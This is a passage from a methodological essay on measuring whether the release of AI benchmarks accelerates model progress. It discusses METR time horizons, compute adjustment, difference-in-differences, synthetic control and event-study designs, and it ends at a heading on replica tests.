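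This test detects acceleration but doesn't estimate the effect of a benchmark's release. The best-fitting description uses a separate line for each of two types of model, with the lines overlapping from September 2024 to February 2025. None of the eight curves includes a benchmark's release date. The capabilities index has no single release date to use, because it combines dozens of benchmarks that came out years apart. Developers aiming at popular benchmarks could explain the acceleration, but so could a better training method that happened to suit mathematics and code.

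Researchers could still use the method to study releases. They could add a ninth curve that bends at a benchmark's release date and check whether it predicts later scores on that benchmark better than the split between reasoning and other models does. This would estimate the release effect directly, which no published study seems to have done.

### What the timing of METR's graph rules out

METR's time horizons come closer to testing the effect of publication, because METR scored models going back to 2019 and then published all the results at once. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of the tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and defined its time horizon as the human time at which that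 chance was 50%. The horizon doubled every 212 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. Here, doublings of the horizon replace logits in the equation above.

METR's paper already contained signs of an acceleration, with a doubling time of 104 days for models from 2024 alone. Epoch AI's breakpoint analysis places the bend in METR's series in October 2024, five months before METR published the paper and its graph in March 2025, so publication can't have started the acceleration. One of METR's three groups of tasks, a set of research problems called RE-Bench, had come out before the paper, so this argument applies to the graph and the idea of a time horizon but not to every task behind them.

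The trend does not appear to have steepened further when the paper was published. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication. That is 2.6 doublings, or one every 106 days, almost exactly the pace of 2024.

That comparison is much less precise than it looks. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the end of those nine months, had a horizon of 289 minutes, with a confidence interval from 110 to 1,268. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and is obviously more capable. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon, because an easy set of tasks raises every model's results together.

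Even the slope depends on the tasks, though. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and estimated the horizons of 14 models again. Two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made recent progress look faster:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
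| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure of 197 days still relies on the original tasks for models from before 2023. For models since 2024, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by 20 days. A researcher looking for a bend in March 2025 could easily mistake a revision like this for an effect of publication.

Until March 2026, an error in METR's analysis also exaggerated the recent trend. Its software included a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. METR (2026) reported that fixing the error cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At one doubling every 106 days, a 20% cut is equivalent to about a month of progress.

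The same post found other uncertainties that mostly affect the newest models. Estimates of how long the tasks take people are noisy, and the longest are probably too high. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but would make little difference to models before Opus 4.5. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model did so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

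These corrections matter less for the long-run trend. Dror Poleg, a writer who charts METR's results, gives METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, with models up to April 2026. But METR can't easily extend the series much further. Since May 2026 it has warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

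Equal steps in human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relationship from METR's data instead of assuming a straight line, and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had horizons of under 10 minutes at the start of 2024 and about 39 minutes by December. Most of that rise was in the range where difficulty hardly increases, so some of the acceleration in 2024 may come from measuring difficulty in human time.

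Fithian's result also weakens the comparison between the doubling times of 104 and 106 days. In the nine months after publication, horizons went from about one hour to about five, a range where each doubling takes more ability than it did in the easy stretch. If he is right, ability could have grown faster after March 2025 even though the doubling time did not change, but this would not show that the graph caused the increase.

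The evidence for a later speedup is stronger. In November 2026, METR reported on its review of internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in the company's own research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

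If we fit a time series with T set to March 2025 and data up to late 2026, b3 would include this speedup, and we would attribute it to the graph. The timing doesn't rule out that the graph caused it, since October 2025 came after publication. But if the graph had worked mainly by attracting investment, we would expect the speedup to have come from faster growth in computing power, and METR is confident that it didn't.

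## How can growing compute and new training methods be told apart from the effect of release?

Faster research inside one company could change the trend in scores just as a benchmark comes out, but so could other improvements in AI. Developers also train models with more computing power every year, let them use more computation on each answer, and improve their algorithms and data. All of this would raise scores even if the benchmark had never been released.

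### How fast the other causes are growing

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, it has grown fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI also estimates that new techniques and better data make training about three times more efficient each year.

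Developers spend more on each answer too. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold each year, even though the price of reaching any fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold each year. The best models are larger than their predecessors and write out much longer reasoning.

Reasoning models arrived more suddenly. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. On Epoch AI's trend lines, reasoning models started about 4.7 index points above other models of that date, or about nine months of progress at the older pace of 6 points a year. Epoch AI warns that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Models began to write out their reasoning and use more computation per answer, and developers relied more on reinforcement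 learning, which has a model practise tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

### Steady growth and changes of pace

A cause that grows steadily doesn't bias the estimate of a bend in the trend at release. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds one logit to a benchmark's scores, and compute grows fivefold a year, then compute adds log10(5), or about 0.7, logits a year both before and after release. In the interrupted time series, this is part of b1, the slope before release.

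A change in the growth rate of compute can be mistaken for an effect of release. If developers went from increasing compute fivefold a year to tenfold a year in the month of the release, compute would add 1.0 logit a year instead of 0.7. The fit would give b3 = 0.3, the same as the release effect in the earlier example. A slowdown in compute growth would lower b3 and could hide a real effect.

Training compute has grown fairly steadily by Epoch AI's estimate, although a single six-year trend could hide a year of unusually fast or slow growth. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown less steadily, by roughly sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

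Reasoning models are a bigger problem. Progress on Epoch AI's index rose from 6 points a year to 14 after they arrived. If they sped up progress on another benchmark by the same proportion, a pace of 1.5 logits a year would become 3.5. The extra 2 logits a year are almost seven times the release effect of 0.3 that the researcher is looking for, so a small error in estimating the effect of reasoning models could hide the effect of release.

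Researchers can try to account for new training methods by giving reasoning models their own trend line, as Epoch AI did. To detect an effect of release, they then need enough reasoning models from before it to estimate how fast these models were already improving. FrontierMath came out in November 2024, and Epoch AI's data contain only two reasoning models from before that month, both launched by OpenAI on the same day, which is too few to estimate that trend. A researcher could instead check whether GPT-4.5 and other late models without reasoning beat their own earlier trend on FrontierMath. But Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as a reasoning model, so the developers of these late models had at most a few months to respond to the benchmark. A benchmark from 2026 is easier to study in this respect because many reasoning models came out before it.

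It isn't certain that reasoning models caused the acceleration of 2024. A forum post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, cites a fit in which METR's faster trend starts in February or March 2024, about half a year before o1-preview, and notes that several models without built-in reasoning follow that trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in METR's series to October 2024. If the earlier date is right, adjusting for reasoning models would leave part of the acceleration unexplained, and a study could wrongly attribute that part to a benchmark released that spring.

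### When the bend comes before the benchmark

Progress in AI also influences when benchmarks appear. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that what models can do affects which tests people write. The post suggests that a shared measurement flaw may therefore explain why METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index both show an acceleration in 2024. If so, the two don't corroborate each other.

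Suppose models make no progress at finding mistakes in proofs until January, when a new training method starts to improve them by 1.5 logits a year. A group notices the improvement in March, writes a benchmark for the skill and publishes it in December. With two years of evenly spaced models on each side, a fit with T in December will on average show a slope of about 0.7 logits a year before release and 1.5 after. None of the apparent effect of 0.8 logits a year is due to the release, because the improvement began earlier and prompted the group to write the benchmark.

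Scores for older models can reveal this if they are precise enough to show that progress sped up eleven months early, but often they won't be. Epoch AI's interval for the date of the bend in its index was 17 months wide, and scores near zero could hide the start of the improvement.

Groups also write new tests because models already score near the maximum on the old ones, as when Humanity's Last Exam followed MMLU. This can bias the estimate in the other direction. Scores approach the maximum soonest when progress has been unusually fast, and some of that speed may have been luck, for example if three strong models happened to launch within a few months. Progress will then tend to return towards its normal pace just after the new test comes out, so the test will seem to have slowed progress, or the estimate will miss a real speedup.

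Benchmark builders could help by publishing when and why they decided to write the benchmark. A researcher could then exclude models that came out between that date and the benchmark's release, or test for a change in the rate of progress at both dates. The most useful benchmarks for this purpose would be those whose timing had little to do with AI progress, such as one delayed six months by a funding gap.

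### Adjusting for compute by regression

If compute did change its pace near the release, a researcher can add it to the equation:

logit(score) = b0 + b1·t + b2·D + b3·(t − T)·D + b4·log10(compute) + error

The new coefficient, b4, is the gain in logits from ten times as much training compute, among models of the same date. b3 is now the change in pace that compute doesn't account for. The researcher can add similar terms for the cost of each answer and for whether a model is a reasoning model.

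The regression can separate the effect of compute on scores from that of time only if models from the same date used different amounts of compute. Among the very best models, compute rises almost in step with time, so a regression on those models alone can't separate the two. Including smaller models helps, but developers often train them on the output of larger ones, in which case a small model's own compute understates the total used to make it.

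The adjustment also needs compute figures, which outsiders don't have for most closed models of 2026. In July 2026, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had an estimate was still that of Grok 4, a model from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Since training compute has been growing fivefold a year, the estimates are probably missing larger runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five large developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models), but the amount that went into any one model can't be worked out from a company's total. Researchers have compared 56 models while adjusting for compute, but they did so to study practice on test tasks, not the effect of releases.

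Rough guesses at compute correct only part of the bias. Suppose that models of the same date typically differ by half of a tenfold step (a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log10 scale), and that the researcher's estimates have random errors of 0.3. The regression will recover only a fraction of compute's real effect:

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.74

The other 26% ends up in the remaining terms. If compute growth rose from fivefold to tenfold at the release, creating a false effect of 0.3 logits a year, the adjusted estimate would still include about 0.08 logits a year of that effect. Errors that all run in one direction, such as underestimating the compute of every model from 2026, could bias the estimate more.

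Results can also depend on the chosen curve. The equation assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of logits. But it might add 1 logit for the models before release and 1.4 for the larger ones afterwards, because the benchmark's problems need several skills that only larger models can combine. If compute grows steadily at fivefold a year, progress from compute would then rise from 0.7 to about 1.0 logit a year. A term that allows a bend at T would fit this pattern very well, and the researcher would find a release effect of nearly 0.3 logits a year that comes from assuming a straight line. Both curves may fit the data well. Epoch AI found that several of its eight curves predicted scores about equally well.

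Access to a company's records solves only some of these problems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared data on its training runs and computing power, so METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. But the estimated speedup still varied with the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9, and an estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the lower estimate may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

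The choice of the "before" period matters too. According to Infobae, METR also cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later growth look like an acceleration.

### How much of the gain on GPQA Diamond goes with higher spending

*The Price of Progress* shows how much this kind of adjustment can change a trend. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for the price of running a benchmark, which outsiders can observe even for closed models. They took each model's token count on a benchmark from Epoch AI's records, and token prices from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website from April 2024 to October 2025, always using the cheapest provider. They multiplied the two to get the cost of a full run. For GPQA Diamond, they had 138 data points from 93 models, because a model whose price changed appears more than once.

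They then regressed the logit of the score on the date, first alone and then with the log of the price. If part of the improvement came from using models that cost more to run, adding price should shrink the coefficient on the date. They did this for all the models, for those with the best score at any given time, and for the "best-value" ones, which no other model matched or beat on score at the same or a lower cost.

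| Benchmark | Models | Data points | Logits a year | Logits a year, adjusted for price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Best value | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | Best score | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best value | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| AIME-style mathematics | Best value | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| AIME-style mathematics | Best score | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

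Higher spending per run was associated with roughly half of the progress on GPQA Diamond among the best-value models, and about 40% among all models. On the mathematics test, which imitates a contest for American school students, the share was about 15% among the best-value models. A model that cost $0.10 to run on that test scored about as well as a $1.00 model had three months earlier. The SWE-bench data are too limited to estimate this share, since the unadjusted figure of 1.10 has a standard error of 0.57.

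Adjusting for price made no difference for the seven best-scoring models on GPQA Diamond. Their scores already followed such a straight line over time that there was almost no variation left for price to explain, and seven models are too few to be conclusive. With five models on the mathematics test, the regression implausibly implied that spending more lowers the score. Adjusting for spending may therefore do nothing for the estimate, or make it worse, when a study uses only record-setting models.

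Gundlach and colleagues report that the frontier trend on GPQA Diamond is 48% higher than the price-adjusted one. That figure appears to come from comparing the 1.00 for the best-scoring models with the 0.68 for the best-value ones, so part of the gap may come from comparing different sets of models. The fall from 1.30 to 0.68 is a cleaner measure, because both figures come from the same 53 data points.

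Larger models take more compute to train and cost more to run, so price partly reflects training compute. It also depends on competition and profit margins. The study therefore doesn't show that developers could have had half of the gain just by paying for longer answers. It also can't estimate the effect of GPQA's release, because all of its prices date from after the test came out in 2023. To estimate that effect, a researcher would need to include each model only once, at its launch date, and have enough models from before the release.

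### When adjustment removes part of the effect

Adjusting for spending on the benchmark's task is a mistake if the release caused that spending. A diagram of the problem would have arrows from causes to effects and four boxes: the release, the general growth of AI, spending on the task, and the score.

General growth has an arrow to each of the other boxes (release, spending and score) because it influences when people publish benchmarks, gives developers more to spend, and raises scores in other ways. Spending has an arrow to the score because more practice on a task usually helps. The release also has an arrow directly to the score because models can memorise published items. It may have another to spending, if developers put more reinforcement learning into a task once customers can see the models' scores on it.

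If that last arrow is absent, spending rose only because AI was growing. General growth is then a confounder, and adjusting for spending removes some of the bias it causes. If the arrow is present, the release raises scores partly by increasing spending, so adjusting for spending removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

The slope might rise by 0.5 logits a year at release, but by only 0.2 after adjusting for spending. If developers would have spent the extra money anyway, the release effect is 0.2. If they spent it because of the benchmark, the effect is 0.5, of which 0.3 came through spending. The scores and spending figures are the same in both cases, so no regression on them can distinguish the two. If the release caused only some of the extra spending, the effect is between 0.2 and 0.5.

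METR's task descriptions illustrate this ambiguity. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a developer who reads them could hire data vendors such as Scale, Mercor and Surge to supply more tasks of the same kind for training. METR's publication would have caused that spending. But the post notes that OpenAI has been explicit about targeting these skills, and the company might have bought the same data even if METR had published nothing. The longer reasoning that raised scores on GPQA Diamond is just as hard to classify. Developers may have adopted it because it did well on tests like GPQA, or because it made their models better at nearly everything.

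Adjusting for a path also creates a subtler error. If the release raised spending on mathematics, a developer that spent as much before the release must have had some other reason to, such as an unusually strong mathematics team, which would also raise its model's score. Comparing models with equal spending therefore compares ordinary developers after the release with unusually committed ones before it, which makes even the remaining effect of the release look too small.

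For anyone worried about faster AI progress, the total effect of release matters, including any effect through spending. The safest approach is to adjust only for things that the release couldn't have changed. This rules out adjusting for spending on a particular task, but allows adjusting for a company's total computing power for a while after release. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so any that open within a year of a benchmark's release were probably under construction before it. However, companies can rent existing chips sooner than that, and over longer periods the release can also affect computing power through investment. If investors paid for new data centres because of a striking graph, their computing power would be part of the release effect.

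## Can other benchmarks show what would have happened without the release?

Growing compute and new training methods raise scores on many benchmarks at once. A researcher can therefore account for them without measuring them, by checking how much progress on other benchmarks sped up over the same period. If progress on a new mathematics test and an older one sped up equally, the new test's release probably wasn't the reason.

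Economists call this difference-in-differences. Among the examples that Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller give in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010) is a study of New Jersey's minimum wage. When the state raised it, Card and Krueger compared the change in employment at fast-food restaurants there with the change in neighbouring Pennsylvania. Scores on benchmarks rise anyway, so here it makes more sense to compare changes in slope:

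estimate = (change in the released benchmark's slope) − (change in the comparison's slope)

| | Logits a year before release | Logits a year after release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Comparison benchmark | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The estimated release effect is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 logits a year. An interrupted time series on the released benchmark alone would have given 0.8, because that design treats the whole acceleration as an effect of the release.

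The estimate of 0.3 is right only if the released benchmark's slope would also have risen by 0.5 without the release. Economists call this kind of assumption parallel trends. The two slopes can differ before the release, but without it they would have to change by the same amount. Nobody can check this directly, though it's more believable if the two series sped up and slowed down together before the release.

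Even a cause that affects every model equally can break the assumption, because some benchmarks respond more sharply to capability than others. In Ho and colleagues' statistical model, a benchmark's slope over time is α times the yearly growth in capability. Suppose that growth rises from 0.4 to 0.6 units a year. The slope of a comparison benchmark with an α of 2.5 rises from 1.0 to 1.5 logits a year, while that of a released benchmark with an α of 4 rises from 1.6 to 2.4. The difference-in-differences is again 0.3, but this time the release had no effect. Dividing each slope by its α fixes the problem if the researcher estimates α from models older than the release.

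### When the release changes the comparison too

The method also assumes that the release does not affect progress on the comparison benchmark. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption "interference". *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) illustrates it with car theft in Buenos Aires, where police began guarding certain blocks after a terrorist attack in 1994. Thieves might have moved to the surrounding blocks, or the police might have deterred theft there too. Without knowing which happened, it's hard to use theft on the surrounding blocks to estimate how much there would have been on the guarded blocks without the police.

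A benchmark's release can also affect its neighbours in either direction. Developers who train for a new mathematics test may improve their models' results on older mathematics tests. Or they may take people and computing power away from work on other skills. Each row of this table fits the slopes in the first example:

| Effect of the release on the comparison's slope | Comparison's change without the release | True effect on the released benchmark |
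|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Raised it by 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Lowered it by 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

In the second row, the comparison would have sped up by only 0.3 without the release, so the release caused the remaining 0.5 of the released benchmark's 0.8 speedup. In the third row, the comparison would have sped up by 0.7 if developers hadn't neglected it, so the release caused only 0.1. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) proves that, in general, the method estimates the effect on the treated group minus the average spillover onto the comparison group. To get the true effect, we have to add the spillover back, but we can't determine its size or sign from the scores.

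Interference also changes which effect we should estimate. Celli and colleagues argue that the most relevant effect for policy is usually the average over everyone, including those the policy affected only indirectly. If these two benchmarks made up all of AI, the average effect would be 0.35 logits a year in the second row and −0.05 in the third. The same four slopes could therefore come from a release that sped up AI considerably or one that slowed it slightly.

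If a release attracts investment that raises scores on every benchmark, none is left as an unaffected comparison. Celli and colleagues show that comparing groups then can't recover the total effect, but that forecasting from the treated group's own past can, at least in the short term, if the earlier trend was stable enough to extrapolate. For benchmarks, this is the interrupted time series design again, so the effect of a new training method could still be mistaken for an effect of the release.

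Other releases can interfere as well. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, points out that treated units affect one another, so a change in one partly reflects the treatment of its neighbours. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam came out within a few months of each other, and both test difficult mathematics. A rise in scores on either could be partly due to the other's release.

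### What makes a good comparison

The ideal comparison benchmark tests a similar ability at a similar difficulty, benefits equally from new training methods, and gets no attention from developers. Difficulty matters because scores near the floor or the ceiling can hide an acceleration. If the two benchmarks respond differently to new methods, the effect of those methods can be mistaken for an effect of the release. For example, the trend on the coding test WeirdML V2 didn't change when reasoning models arrived, so that test would be a poor comparison for FrontierMath, where those models may have caused a jump.

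It is hard to find a comparison benchmark that responds to new methods as the released benchmark does but is unaffected by the release. A set of unpublished olympiad problems would probably respond to new methods much as FrontierMath does, but it would also respond to any training that developers did for FrontierMath. That training is less likely to affect GeoBench, which uses photographs, but a method that improves mathematical reasoning may do little for GeoBench either. Abadie (2021) describes the same problem in studies of regions. Neighbouring regions are good comparisons because they share economic shocks with the region under study, but they are also the most likely to be affected by its policies.

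One response to these problems is to compare the released benchmark with several others, some close to it in subject and some further away. Economists who study housing projects or levees often do something similar by estimating how the effect on house prices changes with distance from the site. A researcher could estimate FrontierMath's release effect against other mathematics tests, against physics and coding tests, and against image recognition tests. If all three estimates are about 0.3, neither problem is likely to be large. If the estimate is 0.1 against mathematics and 0.5 against image recognition, the release may have raised scores on the other mathematics tests, which makes 0.1 too low, or a new method may have helped mathematics more than image recognition, which makes 0.5 too high.

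It's also much harder to measure distance between skills than between houses. Even with physical distances, Celli and colleagues found in simulations on a map of American counties that drawing the boundary of the spillovers in the wrong place left affected counties in the comparison group. Researchers studying benchmarks could easily make the same mistake by assuming that training on mathematics doesn't help with code.

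Researchers can more easily control how much attention a comparison benchmark gets from developers than how similar it is to the released benchmark. If the comparison test is hidden, for example, developers can't practise on its items, although they can still train for the skill it tests.

### Mixing several benchmarks into one comparison

Often no single benchmark is a good match, but a combination of several may be. Abadie and colleagues developed this idea, called synthetic control, to study a tobacco control programme that California introduced in 1988. No other state had quite the same smoking history, so they built a "synthetic California" from a weighted average of other states. They chose weights that were zero or positive, added up to one, and made the synthetic version match California as closely as possible before the programme. By 2000, annual cigarette sales per person were about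 26 packs lower in California than in the synthetic version.

Suppose the released benchmark had a slope of 1.0 logits a year before release. The researcher has a knowledge test with a slope of 0.6 and a mathematics test with a slope of 1.6. Weights of 60% and 40% reproduce the earlier trend:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 1.0

After the release, the knowledge test's slope rises to 0.7 and the mathematics test's to 2.7. The mixture's slope is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 2.7 = 1.5, so if the released benchmark's slope is 1.8, the estimated effect of the release is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3. A real study would match the mixture to the benchmark's whole path of scores before the release, because many mixtures can reproduce a single slope.

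Unlike ordinary difference-in-differences, this method allows hidden causes to change over time. It assumes that each benchmark has a fixed sensitivity to each hidden cause, such as models' ability to reason at length, whose strength varies from year to year. If a mixture of other benchmarks has the same sensitivities as the released benchmark, a sudden improvement in reasoning raises scores on both equally. Nobody can observe the sensitivities, but a mixture that closely tracks the released benchmark over a long enough period should have roughly the right ones.

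A mixture of other benchmarks can account only for causes that were already affecting scores before the release. The proof by Abadie and colleagues requires each hidden cause to have had a distinct effect on the earlier data, and a method that didn't exist yet had no effect. Two mixtures could fit FrontierMath's earlier scores equally well and then respond quite differently to reasoning models, and we would have almost no basis in the data from before November 2024 for choosing between them.

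New benchmarks also tend to be harder than earlier ones. If the best models score 2% on the released test and at least 10% on all the others, no weighted average of the others can match it. Abadie suggests matching changes instead of levels, for example by subtracting each benchmark's average score from before the release. This is reasonable as long as scores are in logits and well away from the floor and ceiling. He also warns that with few observations from before the release, a weighted average can fit closely by chance. This would be very likely with eight older models and twelve candidate benchmarks.

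The similarity problem is worse here because the fitting procedure gives the most weight to whichever benchmark tracked the released one best, which is often the one most similar to it. In Abadie's example of German reunification, Austria made up 42% of the synthetic West Germany, although reunification may have hurt Austria's economy too. Cao and Dowd (2019) reanalysed the Californian data in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* and found evidence of spillovers to other states.

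A researcher could drop the close relatives, at the cost of a worse match. Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, keep them and solve for the contamination. Suppose the release has an effect E1 on the released benchmark and E2 on a related test. The related test has a weight of 0.5 in the released benchmark's mixture, and the released benchmark has a weight of 0.4 in a second mixture, built to match the related test. The rest of each mixture is unaffected. The two comparisons then estimate:

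E1 − 0.5 × E2 = 0.4

E2 − 0.4 × E1 = 0

The only solution is E1 = 0.5 and E2 = 0.2. The first comparison alone would have given 0.4. The researcher doesn't have to assume a direction for the spillover to make this correction, but does need to know which benchmarks the release might have affected and to have others that it didn't affect.

Abadie and colleagues check whether an estimate could be due to chance by repeating the analysis on each comparison unit as if it had been the treated one. A release effect is credible if the released benchmark departs from its mixture much more than the others depart from theirs. With 11 comparison benchmarks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 8%. Reaching the usual 5% requires at least 19 comparisons.

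Benchmark builders could make such studies more trustworthy by publishing the weights on the day of release, so that nobody can choose the comparison to suit the result. Abadie notes that researchers can calculate the weights before they have any later outcomes. The builders could score older models on their new test and use those scores to work out the best mixture of other benchmarks.

### Pooling many releases

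A single benchmark's release may coincide with an unusually good model or a new training method. An event study reduces this problem by aligning many benchmarks by release date and averaging progress before and after. If twenty releases are spread over six years, one strong model affects only a few of them. Averaging helps much less if most of the releases fall within a few months of the arrival of reasoning models.

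Different release dates can also give the estimated effect the wrong sign. Suppose scores on benchmarks A and B would both rise by 1.5 logits a year without a release. A comes out in January 2024 and B in January 2025. Because models take time to build, each release adds only 0.1 logits in its first year and another 0.3 in its second. During 2025, B therefore rises by 1.6 logits and A by 1.8. A researcher who uses A as the comparison for B would estimate that B's release changed its scores by −0.2 logits that year, when the true effect was +0.1.

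A benchmark that is still responding to its own release is a poor guide to what would have happened without one. The standard regression for this kind of data, two-way fixed effects, uses such benchmarks as comparisons automatically. It estimates a baseline for each benchmark, a shift for each date, and a single effect shared by all releases. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) showed that this regression gives some effects negative weights in the average, so that a larger effect lowers the estimate. Negative weights are most likely for benchmarks released early and for periods when most benchmarks have already been released. Estimating the effect separately by time since release doesn't necessarily help, because those estimates can also contain negative weights, according to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022).

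Benchmarks released earlier would be acceptable comparisons if every release caused an immediate jump in scores that never grew or shrank, as *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains. A release that permanently raises the pace of progress doesn't meet this condition, because its effect on scores grows every year.

Including enough tests that are never published would also remove the negative weights. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) gives an exact condition based on counting observations. With ten public benchmarks, one release per quarter and a year of scores before the first release, the researcher would need at least twelve such tests.

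Avoiding bad comparisons from the start is simpler. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) describes a method by Callaway and Sant'Anna that compares each treated group only with groups that are never treated or not yet treated. The method can also allow for effects that start a known number of periods before treatment, as they might at a company with early access to a benchmark.

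Retroactive scoring makes "not yet released" comparisons possible for benchmarks. To study A's release, the researcher runs the models of 2024 on B, which nobody could target until 2025. In the example, A rises by 1.6 logits that year and B by 1.5, and the difference of 0.1 is the correct answer. The comparison ends when B comes out, so it can't measure effects that take longer than a year. B's designers may also have removed questions that the models of 2024 could answer, which would distort the scores used in the comparison.

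### How much do benchmarks have in common?

No published study seems to have applied these designs to benchmark releases, but existing scores give some idea of how well they might work. *One Capability or Many?* used the 6 July 2026 leaderboard from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its main analysis covers 12 benchmarks and the 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) with scores on all of them. The rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks were all positive and averaged 0.79. Model release date explained about half of the variation in the main shared factor (R² = 0.505).

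The paper then removed each benchmark's straight-line trend over time and repeated the analysis. The main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so there may have been no drop. Either way, benchmarks seem to share more than a tendency for newer models to do better. Among models of the same date, those unusually good at one test tend to be good at the others.

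This is encouraging for comparison designs, because subtracting one benchmark from another should remove much of the variation unrelated to the release. But it doesn't show that two benchmarks would speed up equally. The paper puts every benchmark on the same scale before comparing them, which hides differences in α. Two series can be perfectly correlated even if one rises twice as fast as the other.

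The results might also help a researcher studying GPQA Diamond choose which benchmarks to compare it with. In the paper's three-factor analysis of the date-adjusted scores, GPQA Diamond was grouped with tests of following instructions and reading long documents, which might therefore be better comparisons than the tests of using a computer terminal, which fell into another group. This grouping is tentative because the paper's statistical rule for choosing the number of factors supported only one.

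A change that affected only one benchmark would have to appear in the part of its scores that other benchmarks can't predict. For four tests of professional and tool-using work, the average of the other eleven benchmarks predicted about 77% of the variation between models, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If scores on a test had a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the error for a single model would be 0.7 logits, more than twice the 0.3 logits that a release might add in a year. Using several factors instead of one average raised the share of variation predicted to about 81%.

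Averaging over many models shrinks this error. With ten models on each side of the release, the standard error of a single benchmark's slope change was 0.28 logits a year in the earlier example. If the comparison benchmark is just as noisy and the same models take both tests, the standard error of the difference-in-differences is:

0.28 × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between a model's departures from the two trend lines. If ρ is zero, the comparison adds noise and raises the standard error to 0.40. At 0.5 it doesn't change the standard error, and at 0.8 it lowers it to 0.18. Reliably detecting a change of 0.3 logits a year would then take about 32 models on each side instead of 80. A correlation that high is most likely between similar benchmarks, such as two tests of competition mathematics, but similar benchmarks are also the most likely to affect each other.

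## What do newly written copies of a test reveal?

The closest possible comparison for a benchmark is a replica test, made by the same method but with new questions that no model has seen. The close similarity is an advantage here, although it is a problem when comparing two different benchmarks. Practice on the benchmark's kind of question and real improvements in ability should raise both scores about equally, while memorised answers raise only the public test's score. The gap between the two scores therefore isolates the item-specific gain.

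### How to write a replica

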